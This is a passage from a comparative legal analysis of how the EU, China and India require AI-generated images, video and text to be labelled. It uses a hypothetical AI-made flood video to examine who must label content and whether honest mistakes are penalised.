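The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic wave in an invented village counts, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The clip of downtown San Francisco under water qualifies.

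The deployer's intent does not affect this test. A company that generates a flood scene to illustrate a blog post about drainage has made a deep fake if readers would take it for a photograph, even if the company didn't mean to fool anyone. The test depends on how the content would appear to its audience in context, which a deployer can misjudge in good faith. It could know that a picture was AI-made and still not realise that it needed a label.

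The Commission asks deployers to consider the whole audience they can reasonably foresee, rather than an average viewer. If children or people with little experience of AI are likely to see the content, it may be enough that the content would mislead them. However, deployers need not anticipate that third parties will spread the content beyond that audience. The guidelines give the example of a deep fake shown only to a website's subscribers. The test resembles negligence in one respect, because it holds deployers responsible for what they should have foreseen about viewers.

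Suppose a visual-effects studio shows an AI-generated flood scene to subscribers who all know how it was made. A subscriber copies it to a public site, where people think it is real. The subscriber is not a deployer, and the studio may have had no duty to label the scene for its original audience. If so, neither has broken Article 50, although the public has seen a convincing, unlabelled fake.

### Text that an editor has checked

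Article 50(4) also requires deployers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission's examples of such text include an article comparing diets, a listed company's report to investors and a weather service's storm warning on social media. The rule doesn't cover novels or most advertising copy.

Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects the review to deal with the substance of the text and, at a minimum, to include fact-checking. Correcting grammar does not count, nor does approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content. The text loses its exemption if someone uses AI to rewrite it after the editor has approved it. The publisher should also make the name and contact details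 of whoever is responsible easy to find.

This exemption makes what an editor knew less important. If a reporter uses a chatbot to draft a story about a flood and the editor checks every fact as usual, the newspaper need not label the story, even if the editor never learned about the chatbot. If nobody checked the story, the newspaper is in a weaker position, because it is harder to show that a person took responsibility for the article or that readers were warned.

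Deep fakes have no equivalent exemption. A broadcaster that generates a realistic flood video with AI must label it even if editors have approved it. If the broadcaster only shows footage that someone else generated, it is not a deployer, so it does not breach Article 50 when an editor fails to spot that the footage is AI-generated, though the failure might matter under other rules.

### Fines, and whether they need fault

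The fine for breaching Article 50 can be up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower figure. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, and a freelancer with a turnover of €40,000 could face one of up to €1,200. Authorities must keep fines proportionate, and the European Commission lists the "negligent or intentional character" of the breach among the factors they should consider when deciding whether to fine and how much.

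It is unclear whether an authority must prove at least negligence before it can fine anyone, or whether negligence only affects the size of the fine. The Court of Justice answered almost the same question about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, in two judgments on 5 December 2023.

In the first case, *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), the Berlin data protection authority had fined a German property company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. A German court asked whether an objective breach was enough for a fine or whether the company had to be at fault. In the second, C-683/21, Lithuania's data protection authority had fined the National Public Health Centre €12,000 over a COVID-19 app that an outside company had developed.

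In both cases, the Court held that authorities can fine an organisation under the GDPR only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The GDPR's list of factors for setting a fine includes whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and the Court observed that nothing on the list pointed to liability without fault. It also reasoned that the EU legislature had not thought fines without fault necessary for a high level of data protection. Allowing countries to add them would have undermined the uniform rules the GDPR was meant to create.

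The fault requirement is not very demanding. An organisation is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not know which rule it was breaking. Its managers need not have known about the conduct. In the Lithuanian case, the Court added that an organisation can be fined for what a contractor does on its behalf, unless the contractor acted for its own purposes or in a way the organisation could not reasonably be said to have agreed to.

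Much of this reasoning fits the AI Act, which is also an EU regulation with common rules and large fines. Its list of factors contains almost the same phrase as the GDPR's. But there is a good argument against applying the rulings to it. Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose AI models, expressly requires that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", as Osborne Clarke's text shows. Article 99, which governs fines under Article 50, has no such requirement, and a court could infer that the legislature left it out on purpose.

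The other argument is that Article 99 requires EU countries to set their own penalty rules, within the limits of the Act. The Court has sometimes accepted strict liability where countries had such discretion. In *Urbán* (2012), a case about a Hungarian lorry driver's incomplete tachograph records, it held that strict liability for breaches of road transport rules was compatible with EU law if it served an important public interest and the penalty was proportionate. It objected to Hungary's fine, which was the same for minor and serious breaches.

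The GDPR approach seems more likely to prevail for Article 50, mainly because the two lists of factors are so similar, but no ruling has settled the point. A fault requirement would change little for most deployers, because a company that generates a realistic video and publishes it without a label has usually been at least negligent. It would matter to a company that did not know its editing software used AI, or whose freelancer secretly broke a ban on AI tools. Such a company might also argue that it never decided to use AI and so was not a deployer.

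Fault matters less for orders to fix a problem, because an order to start marking a generator's output is useful whether or not its provider was careless. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that national authorities can require companies to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system, generally within 15 working days.

### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

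A platform that only hosts the flood clip is not a deployer, but it has duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. Under the knowledge-based safe harbour in Article 6, a host is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not actually know about it and, once it does, acts quickly to remove it or block access. For damages claims, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent, which brings the standard closer to negligence. Under Article 8, EU countries cannot require platforms to monitor everything users post.

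Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, anyone can report content they consider illegal. For the purposes of the safe harbour, a notice about a post gives the platform actual knowledge if a careful reader could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint that only says a video is AI-made would not meet that standard, which makes it harder to get genuine footage removed with unsupported complaints. Users can also challenge a platform's decision to take down their post.

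The safe harbour concerns illegal content, and an unlabelled AI video is not automatically illegal. If a private person made the flood clip and another reposted it, neither has broken Article 50, so the missing label is no reason for the platform to treat the clip as illegal. If an insurer generated the clip and unlawfully left off the label, someone could argue that the insurer's post is illegal content, but extending that argument to an innocent repost would undo much of the protection that the AI Act gives to sharers. The European Commission stresses that platforms must judge illegality separately from labelling, so an abusive or infringing image remains unlawful even with an AI label.

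Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public debate. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on realistic fakes among the measures they may use. It covers fakes made with any tool, including skilful human edits, which fall outside Article 50. It also mentions a simple function that lets users identify such content themselves. A professional can meet the Article 50(4) duty on a platform by using its labelling tool, provided the label is clear enough.

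The person who reposted the flood clip will probably see a label added to the post. The platform does not have to find out what the person knew before adding it, and the DSA does not fine the person for posting an unlabelled deep fake. The Commission can fine the platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to manage systemic risks, but only if the breach was intentional or negligent.

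### The code of practice and enforcement so far

The Commission published the final version of its voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026. Deployers who sign it agree to give people clear, visible notice of deep fakes and of AI text on matters of public interest, according to DLA Piper. The Commission has also proposed standard "AI-generated" icons, which Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) reproduces. The code does not extend the labelling duty to anyone else, so ordinary people who share AI-generated content do not have to demonstrate compliance.

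Signing the code mostly affects how a deployer proves compliance. According to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026), the main benefit is that enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply. The guidelines suggest that they compare their own measures with the code's, and warn that authorities may ask them for more information. Following the code can also reduce a fine, but it is not a full defence, because the European Union's amending regulation states that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity.

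Deployers had little time to prepare. Many waited for the final guidelines before deciding what to do, according to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, and those guidelines appeared less than two weeks before the rules took effect. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement of Article 50, while the AI Office is responsible for certain systems, including those built into very large platforms. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority.

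By September 2026 there were no widely reported fines or decisions under Article 50, so there is no enforcement record yet on how authorities treat a deployer who made an honest mistake. The Commission had opened a formal investigation into risks linked to generative AI in January, but under other EU digital law and months before Article 50 applied. A complaint about the flood clip would be a poor test, because the private person who made it and the one who reposted it both fall outside the labelling duty. The authority could investigate only whether the provider of the video generator had marked the clip, and it would first have to find out which generator the clip's maker had used.

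## China: a duty on everyone who posts

China's Labelling Measures cover both people whom the EU's labelling duty leaves out. The stranger who generated the flood clip must declare it as AI-made when posting it, and the Measures make no exception for someone who reposts it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them in March 2025 with the ministries for industry and public security and the broadcasting regulator. They took effect on 1 September 2025, and AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) gives the text in English.

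The Measures apply to text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and any other information made with AI, whether or not it looks real. An AI picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deep fake in the EU, but someone who posts it on a Chinese platform has to declare it.

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a review by the Oxford China Policy Lab, traces the approach to 2019 rules on online audio and video. Rules from 2021 required platforms that discovered unlabelled synthetic content to label it before passing it on. The 2025 Measures assign duties at each stage, including to app stores, which must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling documents.

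### What the AI company adds

The Measures call labels "explicit labels" and markings "implicit labels". A company that offers an AI generator must write a marking with its name or code and a reference number into the metadata of each file. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC bureau responsible for technical rules, wrote in February 2026 that this is because many small and medium-sized platforms lack the technical capacity for watermarks (translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*).

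The company must also add a visible label if the content might confuse the public, although OCPL notes that the rules do not clearly define confusion. A realistic video of a flood in a real city would easily qualify. The label must appear at the start of the video and near the playback area, and it must remain in downloaded copies.

A mandatory national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), took effect on the same day and specifies how to make both kinds of disclosure. According to Xiong's *The Label Mandate*, a visual label must be at least 5 percent of the image's height. Text can carry a small "AI" in the corner, which Yu compares to a trademark sign. Short audio clips can use the rhythm short–long, short–short, Morse code for "AI", instead of a spoken notice.

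Users can ask for a version without the visible label, but the marking in the file stays. The company may agree if its service agreement states that the user must then label the content, and it must keep a record of the request for at least six months. OCPL reports that Dreamina, an image and video generator from TikTok's owner ByteDance, offers label-free output only to paying customers.

If the stranger obtained the flood clip this way, the agreement and the record would make it hard for them to deny knowing that the clip was AI-made and needed a label. Neither document would mention the person who reposted the clip.

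### Whether the user has to know

Article 10 requires users who publish AI content on a platform to "proactively declare it" and to label it with the tool the platform provides. That paragraph doesn't mention knowledge, intent or reasonable care. The next paragraph forbids people to "maliciously" delete, alter, fabricate or conceal labels. A second translation, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also uses "maliciously" there. The drafters included a state of mind in the ban on tampering but not in the duty to declare, which suggests that the duty is strict.

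However, the word "declare" arguably implies that the user knows where the content came from, since people can declare only what they know or at least suspect. The Beijing Internet Court, which hears online disputes, described the duty in similar terms in a case about a platform's own labelling rule. It said that people who use AI tools to create content and then post it should label it truthfully, in accordance with good faith. That description covers the stranger who made and posted the clip, but not the person who reposts it.

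It is also unclear whether every repost counts as publishing. Someone who downloads the flood clip and uploads it to another platform has surely published it, but someone who taps a share button has only pointed others to a post that may already have a label. The Measures do not distinguish between the two.

On the wording alone, strict liability is the better reading for a person who uploads the clip again as a new post. But the Measures set no penalty for failing to declare. Article 13 leaves violations for the authorities to handle under other laws and regulations. Xiong puts the maximum fine at 100,000 yuan without naming the law that sets it. Whether an authority has to prove fault may therefore depend on which law it uses. If it treated the flood clip as a false rumour, for example, it would have to meet the conditions of the law on rumours.

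### Confirmed, possible and suspected

When someone uploads a file, the platform must check the file's metadata for a marking. It then adds one of three labels, depending on what it finds and what the user has declared.

| Label | Trigger | How the reposted flood clip would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed: the content is AI-generated | The metadata contains a marking | The generator's marking is still in the file |
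| Possible: the content may be AI-generated | There is no marking, but the user declares AI use | The marking is gone, and the sharer has doubts and declares the clip to be safe |
| Suspected: the platform suspects AI generation | There is no marking or declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The sharer believes the clip is real, but the platform's software finds signs of AI |

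The platform also writes its own name or code and a reference number into the metadata each time. According to Yu, the file needs to record only the latest platform, which keeps costs down. The metadata of a clip that has passed through four platforms may therefore not show where it first appeared.

None of the triggers depends on what the sharer knew. But the platform applies the "suspected" label only when the user has declared nothing, so the finding that leads it to label the flood clip is also evidence that the sharer broke the duty to declare.

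A clip made with a foreign generator is less likely to get the "confirmed" label, because foreign generators do not have to follow the Chinese standard. OCPL notes that even ByteDance's overseas video generator, Seedance 2.0, omits the watermark by default, and that people in China can reach it through a VPN. People can also deliberately remove labels and markings. If the platform then detects nothing, the flood clip circulates without a label.

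A user's declaration produces only the "possible" label, even if the user made the clip and knows it is AI-generated. This is sensible because the platform cannot verify the declaration. A cautious user can still declare real footage as AI-generated to avoid the risk of failing to disclose. The Measures forbid malicious fabrication of labels and improper labelling that harms other people's rights, but a mistaken declaration made out of caution is not malicious.

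### What platforms do to users who declare nothing

Platforms punish users under their own terms. OCPL reports that Rednote, the lifestyle-sharing app also known as Xiaohongshu, warns that it will restrict the distribution of unlabelled AI content and may suspend or ban accounts for repeated or severe violations. The person who reposts the flood clip in good faith is therefore most likely to receive a "suspected" label and perhaps a smaller audience, and the platform can impose either without finding that person at fault.

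A rule from May 2026 gives this person a better option. Platforms must now require users to choose a label before publishing a short video (Xinhua, *China mandates content labeling for short videos*, 2026). The choices are fictional or dramatised content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content, personal opinion, and "no label required", which is for recordings of real life and does not appear on the video. The sharer can truthfully choose "reposted content" without knowing how the clip was made.

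From that choice, viewers learn that the person posting the flood clip did not film it, but not that the flood never happened. It is unclear whether the choice also satisfies Article 10, because the clip is both reposted and AI-generated, and CCTV News' *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026) describes the user as picking one item from the list. About a month after the rule came out, CCTV News tried to post videos on 12 platforms. Ten required a choice, while JD.com and Baidu's publishing service let its reporter publish without one.

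If the user picks the wrong label, the platform has to correct it and then educate and warn the user, according to China Daily's *每日一词* (2026). This is close to a duty to correct after notice, except that the platform corrects the label itself.

Corrections have been far more common than penalties. In roughly the first two months, platforms corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times, removed more than 241,000 videos and took action against over 21,000 accounts, the CAC announced in Xinhua's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026). That is about 60 corrections for every account they acted against. An earlier trial on six platforms followed a similar pattern, with over 600,000 added labels and 3,400 suspended accounts, according to MLex (2026).

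These figures cover every kind of label, and the CAC did not say how many involved AI. The offenders it named in July had staged scenes with actors, so they knew their stories were invented. One scene showed a single father delivering takeaways with his child, and another showed a Bentley driver rescuing stranded newlyweds.

### Tang's answer about driving lessons

A platform can also misjudge whether content is AI-made. The Beijing Internet Court dealt with such a mistake in a dispute between a user called Tang and a technology company, summarised in the court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025). Tang had posted an answer of just over 200 Chinese characters, saying that a job might not earn a student much money but could open up new perspectives, and that the best time to learn to drive was a free holiday before starting full-time work.

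The platform decided that the answer contained undeclared AI content. It hid the answer and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang appealed to the platform without success, then sued for breach of contract and asked the court to reverse the penalties and delete the record of the violation.

The court accepted that the platform could have and enforce a labelling rule. The platform had announced that users must declare AI content, and that it would label undeclared content and limit its circulation. Tang had agreed to this as part of the service contract. The court said that in most disputes of this kind, the user should first produce some evidence of human authorship, such as a draft, an original or a source file.

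But Tang had typed the answer straight into the site, and the court considered it unreasonable to ask for drafts of a short, spontaneous comment. The platform controlled the detection software and had judged its results, so it had to provide evidence or a reasonable explanation for its conclusion.

The platform offered proof that it had registered its algorithm with the authorities, but the court could not tell what the registration had to do with Tang's answer. The platform also said that a person had reviewed the decision. That reviewer had looked for very obvious human emotion in the text, a test the court found neither scientific nor persuasive. The court ruled that the platform had broken the contract and ordered it to restore the answer and delete the record. The platform appealed but later withdrew the appeal, so the ruling stands.

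China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing* cautions that such cases are not binding precedents and that this one may have limited authority. The court published it nine days after the Measures took effect, so the platform had acted under its own terms before the new duty existed. The reasoning still matters because platforms still enforce disclosure through their terms.

The ruling would help someone who reposts genuine flood footage and is penalized for undeclared AI use. This person has no source file because someone else filmed the flood, so asking for one would be as unreasonable as asking Tang for a draft. However, the court's comments on the platform's duty to explain covered only text written on the spot, and another court might expect the person to find out who shot the video.

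The Tang ruling is less helpful to the person who reposts the AI flood clip. Tang won because the platform could not justify its claim that the answer was AI-made. The ruling does not establish that an honest mistake is a defence when the platform can justify such a claim, as it may be able to do for the clip.

The same court did consider fault in two cloned-voice cases where the claimants sought damages. In one, a software company made an AI voice from a voice actor's recordings without her consent, and other companies resold it or used it in an app. The court held that three of these companies were not at fault and owed no damages, although the one with the app still had to apologise in writing. In the other, a bookseller had commissioned a promoter whose videos used a well-known educator's cloned voice. The bookseller was liable because it should have foreseen the risk and checked for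 permission. Both cases concerned personal rights, not labels, but they suggest that anyone suing the unknowing sharer for damages would have to show at least carelessness.

### Whether platforms have to look for AI content

The Measures require platforms to check the metadata of every file and to label content as "suspected" when they find traces of AI, but they do not expressly require platforms to search for those traces. Yu's statement that the system "does not impose mandatory requirements for platforms to detect" AI content is therefore compatible with the "suspected" label, even though a platform can add that label only if it has detected something. Yu explains that the drafters considered what platforms could recognise and chose the cheaper combination of user declarations and whatever signs platforms pick up.

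OCPL reads the duty more strictly, as requiring platforms to actively detect AI content, but agrees that no binding standard says how accurate detection must be. The official guidance is voluntary and vague. A platform that checked for a marking but missed the flood clip has therefore not clearly broken the Measures.

In practice, platforms have good reason to search anyway. Yu also promised strict treatment for platforms that repeatedly fail to fix problems, and the CAC has since ordered several campaigns. Platforms even have a reason to flag too much, because they probably have more to fear from the regulator over AI videos they miss than from users over posts they wrongly flag. Few people will go to court over a one-day ban as Tang did.

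### The official figures and the Oxford review

The largest figures come from Yu, whose bureau helps run the system and who presents it as a model for other countries. Yu reports that in the first four months, AI services including Doubao and DeepSeek labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and platforms including Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), Bilibili, Xiaohongshu and Weibo added notices to more than 220 million posts and other items.

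Neither number measures how much AI content people posted without a label. Dividing one by the other does not give a compliance rate either, because the 150 billion includes text, much of it presumably chatbot answers that nobody posted. A useful rate would require an estimate of the AI content posted without a label, which Yu does not offer.

Yu also cites a survey from one month after the rules began, in which 76.4 percent of respondents had clearly noticed more labels and 60 percent thought the labels helped them recognise AI content. The secretariat of the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which issued guidance on applying the rules, ran the survey. Yu gives no sample size. The result is believable because platforms had just added a very large number of labels, but people can notice more labels even when many fakes remain unlabelled.

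Unlabelled AI videos were still easy to find, according to OCPL, which reviewed the first ten months. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk came across many on Rednote in February 2026. In early June, after another campaign had begun, OCPL found many more there and on WeChat's video channels. These searches were informal, so they show that the problem persisted but not how large it was.

The review also describes human work that platforms had flagged as AI. Rednote and Weibo users complained that this happened when they wrote their own posts in popular formats. So many digital artists had the notice "may contain AI" attached to their work that some began livestreaming themselves as they drew. A brief entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Content Detection Systems Mislabel Human Work* (2026), reports that detectors also misjudged academic papers and that people changed their writing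 to avoid being flagged. (An AI system wrote the entry.)

An artist who draws on camera to avoid suspicion takes on a burden without having done anything wrong. OCPL argues that some people respond by looking for ways to evade detection, which makes the detectors less reliable for everyone else. The review calls this a chilling effect, but it relies on complaints, and nobody has counted how many people posted less.

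Rednote has gone further than the state requires. Between January and April 2026 it dealt with over a million cases of AI-related misconduct, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake AI-generated posts. Most of these cases therefore had little to do with people who forget a label or do not know they need one. OCPL attributes the effort to Rednote's business, which depends on people believing they are talking to other people.

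### Whom the authorities have punished

The CAC has concentrated on companies. On 28 April 2026 it announced action over three ByteDance products that had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and Dreamina. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reported that local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI as well as the Measures, and mentioned no fines. All three products help users make content, so the penalties addressed missing labels at the point where content is created.

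A wider campaign against AI misuse started the same month. By September, its second phase had removed more than 5.61 million items and led to action against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children. Many of these cases may have involved a missing label, but the totals are not a count of labelling offences.

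Two other figures relate more directly to labels. An earlier drive against false information without AI labels dealt with 13,421 accounts, according to a headline listed in a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). Another AI-written database entry, OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), gives a much higher number for the period up to May. Neither source gives the number of account holders who knew their content was AI-made, and some may have shared it unknowingly.

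The police deal with individuals who spread falsehoods, and the cases they publicise involve deliberate fabrication. In August 2026 they released 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, described in Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). A man in Henan province used AI to fake a video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin. Another, in Guangxi, made fake crash videos to attract followers. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

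A third man claimed that a company's official video of a car drifting was AI-generated, and the police treated that claim as a fabrication too. Someone who sees the flood clip and wrongly tells others that a real video is fake could face the same accusation, although this man had also invented a story about a self-driving vehicle hitting a street cleaner.

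## India: user declarations and a platform's knowledge

India, like China, has uploaders declare AI content, but it puts the legal duty on the platform. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) in the official gazette on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They amend rules from 2021 that set conditions for a platform's safe harbour.

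The new rules cover "synthetically generated information", which means images, audio and video that someone has made or altered with a computer so that they look real and people are likely to mistake them for a real person or event. The flood clip meets this definition. The rules exclude text, as well as routine editing such as colour correction if it doesn't change the meaning. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a photograph of a dry street that someone skilfully edited by hand to look flooded would also count.

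### What happens before a post appears

The declaration duty applies to platforms with more than five million registered users in India, according to the law firm JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026). Rule 4(1A) requires such a platform to ask the user whether an upload is synthetic, and to check the answer by technical means, before displaying it. If either the answer or the check confirms that the upload is synthetic, the platform must add a clear label. The ministry's FAQ, reproduced in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, suggests a form that reads "AI-generated: Yes/No". Someone who edited a photograph by hand to show a flooded street could truthfully answer "No", although the photograph is synthetic under the rules.

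A label is not enough for some content. Rule 3(3) requires online services to take reasonable technical measures to stop people from making or sharing unlawful synthetic content, including content that falsely shows an event as having happened in a way that is likely to deceive. The ministry's examples are fabricated recordings of riots, attacks and election violence. An unlabelled video of a flood that never happened is similar, so a platform may have to block it. A clear label might exempt the video, since viewers would no longer be deceived, but the rules don't settle this. Nanda (2026) objects in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* that the ban may cover realistic depictions that merely have the potential to deceive, without any proof of harm.

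### Which verbs "knowingly" governs

Under a proviso to rule 4(1A), a large platform has failed to exercise due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content that breaks the rules. If "knowingly" applies to all three verbs, a platform that never spotted the flood clip has not failed due diligence under this clause. If "knowingly" does not apply to "failed to act upon", the platform has failed due diligence simply by missing the clip.

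"Knowingly" is better read as applying to all three items in the list, since it comes before them all. More importantly, a platform that unknowingly permits a fake has also failed to act on it. If an unknowing failure to act were enough for liability, the platform would be liable in every case that "knowingly" was supposed to exclude, and the word would have no effect. "Act upon" also suggests that the platform had something to act on, such as a complaint or a detector's result.

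Legal commentators paraphrase the clause differently. Mondaq's *Redefining Intermediary Liability* describes a platform that "wilfully allows" the content, while SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and Intermediary Compliance* (2026) lists a failure to act separately from knowingly allowing or promoting. The gazette's Hindi version has its word for "knowingly" in the same place as the English, so it doesn't settle which reading is correct.

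Even if "knowingly" applies to everything in the clause, the clause describes only one way a platform can breach its duties. A platform that installed no checking software would breach the duty to verify, whatever it knew about any particular clip.

The Explanation below the proviso is harder to classify. It extends the platform's responsibility to taking "reasonable and proportionate technical measures" to verify declarations "and to ensure" that nothing synthetic is published "without such declaration or label". This could mean that the platform must take reasonable measures towards both goals, which is close to a negligence standard. It could also mean that the platform must take reasonable measures to verify declarations and must guarantee that no synthetic content is published without a declaration or label, which is close to strict liability.

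The Hindi text differs here. It repeats the word for "to" with each half of the sentence, so the responsibility extends to taking measures and also to ensuring the result, which makes the guarantee look like a separate duty. But English is the authoritative language for Indian rules, and a guarantee would make little sense beside a proviso that depends on what the platform knew. Read very literally, the guarantee would be satisfied even by the flood clip, because a wrong "No" is still a declaration. On the most coherent reading, a platform must run a reasonable checking system and act on what it learns, but isn't liable for every fake the system misses.

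*AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, also treats reasonable measures as the limit of the platform's responsibility, but notes that the rules neither define the required knowledge nor make clear whether a platform could lose its safe harbour over an inadvertent miss.

### From the October draft to the final rules

MeitY could have clarified this after it released a draft, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), for comment in October 2025. The final version keeps the draft's proviso and Explanation word for word.

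The draft required "reasonable and appropriate" measures to verify declarations, while the final rule requires only "appropriate" ones. The change seems to give someone suing a platform only a weak argument that reasonable effort is no longer enough, because the Explanation still refers to reasonable measures and the government information portal Vikaspedia still describes the duty in the draft's words.

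The other changes were larger:

| Subject | October 2025 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Any information that reasonably appears authentic, including text | Realistic audio and visual content, with exceptions for routine editing |
| Size of label | At least 10 percent of the image, or the first 10 percent of the audio | Prominent, with no fixed size |
| Deceptive depictions of events | Label only | Services must take measures to stop them |
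| Services covered by rule 3(3) | Those that help people make synthetic content | Also those that help people share it |
| Time to obey a removal order | Existing limit of 36 hours unchanged | 3 hours |

The final rules cover less content but treat some of it more harshly. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected references to criminal statutes but did not change the "knowingly" clause.

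### Knowledge when safe harbour is at stake

A platform that fails its due diligence risks losing its safe harbour under section 79 of India's Information Technology Act. It would then have to defend itself under ordinary law against claims over its users' posts. Losing protection for the flood clip alone might create no liability, since a fake flood may defame nobody. But the amendment doesn't specify whether a failure affects protection for one post or more widely, and a cautious platform will plan for the wider loss.

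Safe harbour depends on knowledge in both India and the EU, but EU countries cannot require platforms to monitor everything. Indian law now requires large platforms to check every upload, and each check can become evidence of knowledge. Suppose a detector rates a flood clip as 30 percent likely to be synthetic and the platform publishes it without a label. If the clip turns out to be fake, an opponent can argue that the platform knew of the risk and ignored it.

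Complaints have a similar effect, because rule 3(1)(cb) requires a platform to act quickly once it becomes aware of unlabelled synthetic content, whether through its own checks or a user's complaint. This is a considerable change. The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026) explains that lawyers had generally taken the Supreme Court's ruling in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) to mean that platforms needed to act only on a court or government order. A ThePrint commentary on the draft predicted that platforms would purge content regardless of its merits to avoid trouble.

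A platform risks little by wrongly labelling or removing real content. Under Rule 2(1B), it does not lose its safe harbour by removing content in compliance with the rules, and the amendment sets no penalty for labelling real footage as synthetic. Suppose the platform loses 10 units when a wrong label annoys users and 1,000 when it is held liable for an unlabelled fake. If *p* is the chance that a clip is synthetic, a strictly liable platform does best to label the clip whenever *p* × 1,000 is more than (1 − *p*) × 10, which is true when *p* is above about 1 percent.

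Now suppose liability requires knowledge, and the platform expects a court to find that it knew about one in five of the fakes it missed. The expected cost of a miss falls to 200, and the threshold rises to only about 5 percent. Under either rule, the platform labels many clips that are almost certainly real. Nishith Desai Associates expect platforms to over-label for this reason, and warn that users will stop paying attention to the labels.

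### An honest "No"

The person who uploads the flood clip believes that it is real and answers "No". The rules require the platform to obtain an answer but set no penalty for a user who gets it wrong. Whether the user has committed an offence depends on other laws, which have their own fault requirements.

Users face a more immediate risk from the platform's terms. Nishith Desai Associates thinks platforms are likely to require accurate declarations in their terms and may treat a wrong one as a breach, which could get the post removed or the account suspended. Platforms must remind users every three months that breaking the terms can have these consequences, and the required notice has no exception for honest mistakes. But the rules require only "appropriate" action, so a platform can correct the label and leave the account alone.

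If the platform's software detects that the clip is synthetic, the platform labels it or blocks it as deceptive. Otherwise, the clip appears without a label, and the uploader hears nothing more unless someone complains. The rules also provide for disclosing a user's identity to a victim of prohibited synthetic content, where other law allows it, but a clip of a fake flood in an ordinary street has no obvious victim.

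The ministry's sample form has no "I don't know" option, so an Indian user who is unsure has to guess. The safe guess is "Yes", which puts a synthetic label on footage that may be genuine. In China, the same user could truthfully choose "reposted content". Indian platforms could add another option, since the ministry's form is only an example. Someone who uses the share button on an existing post may never see the question, because rule 4(1A) covers displaying, uploading and publishing.

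### WITNESS's objections and the government's case

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, welcomed the narrower definition and the end of the 10 percent label. But *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (WITNESS, 2026) argues that AI detectors are too unreliable to support legal duties. The organisation's own benchmark found that detectors' results vary with file type and context. Genuine footage of abuses could therefore be labelled synthetic while a sophisticated deepfake passes undetected. In its comments on the draft, WITNESS (2025) had asked the ministry to drop automated verification.

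Tech Policy Press' *India Bets on AI Detection* cites an authentic photograph of a protest in Tehran that had gone through an editing tool. The file had no record of what the edit changed, and opponents used detection results to discredit the picture.

WITNESS would rather have AI developers add markings that every platform can read. Rule 3(3) requires services that make synthetic content to label it and embed permanent metadata where feasible. WITNESS accepts that this wording may cover developers, but expects the burden to fall on platforms in practice. The rules also set no common technical standard, so one company's software may be unable to read another company's markings. If markings did work across platforms, a platform could label the flood clip without guessing or relying much on the sharer's answer.

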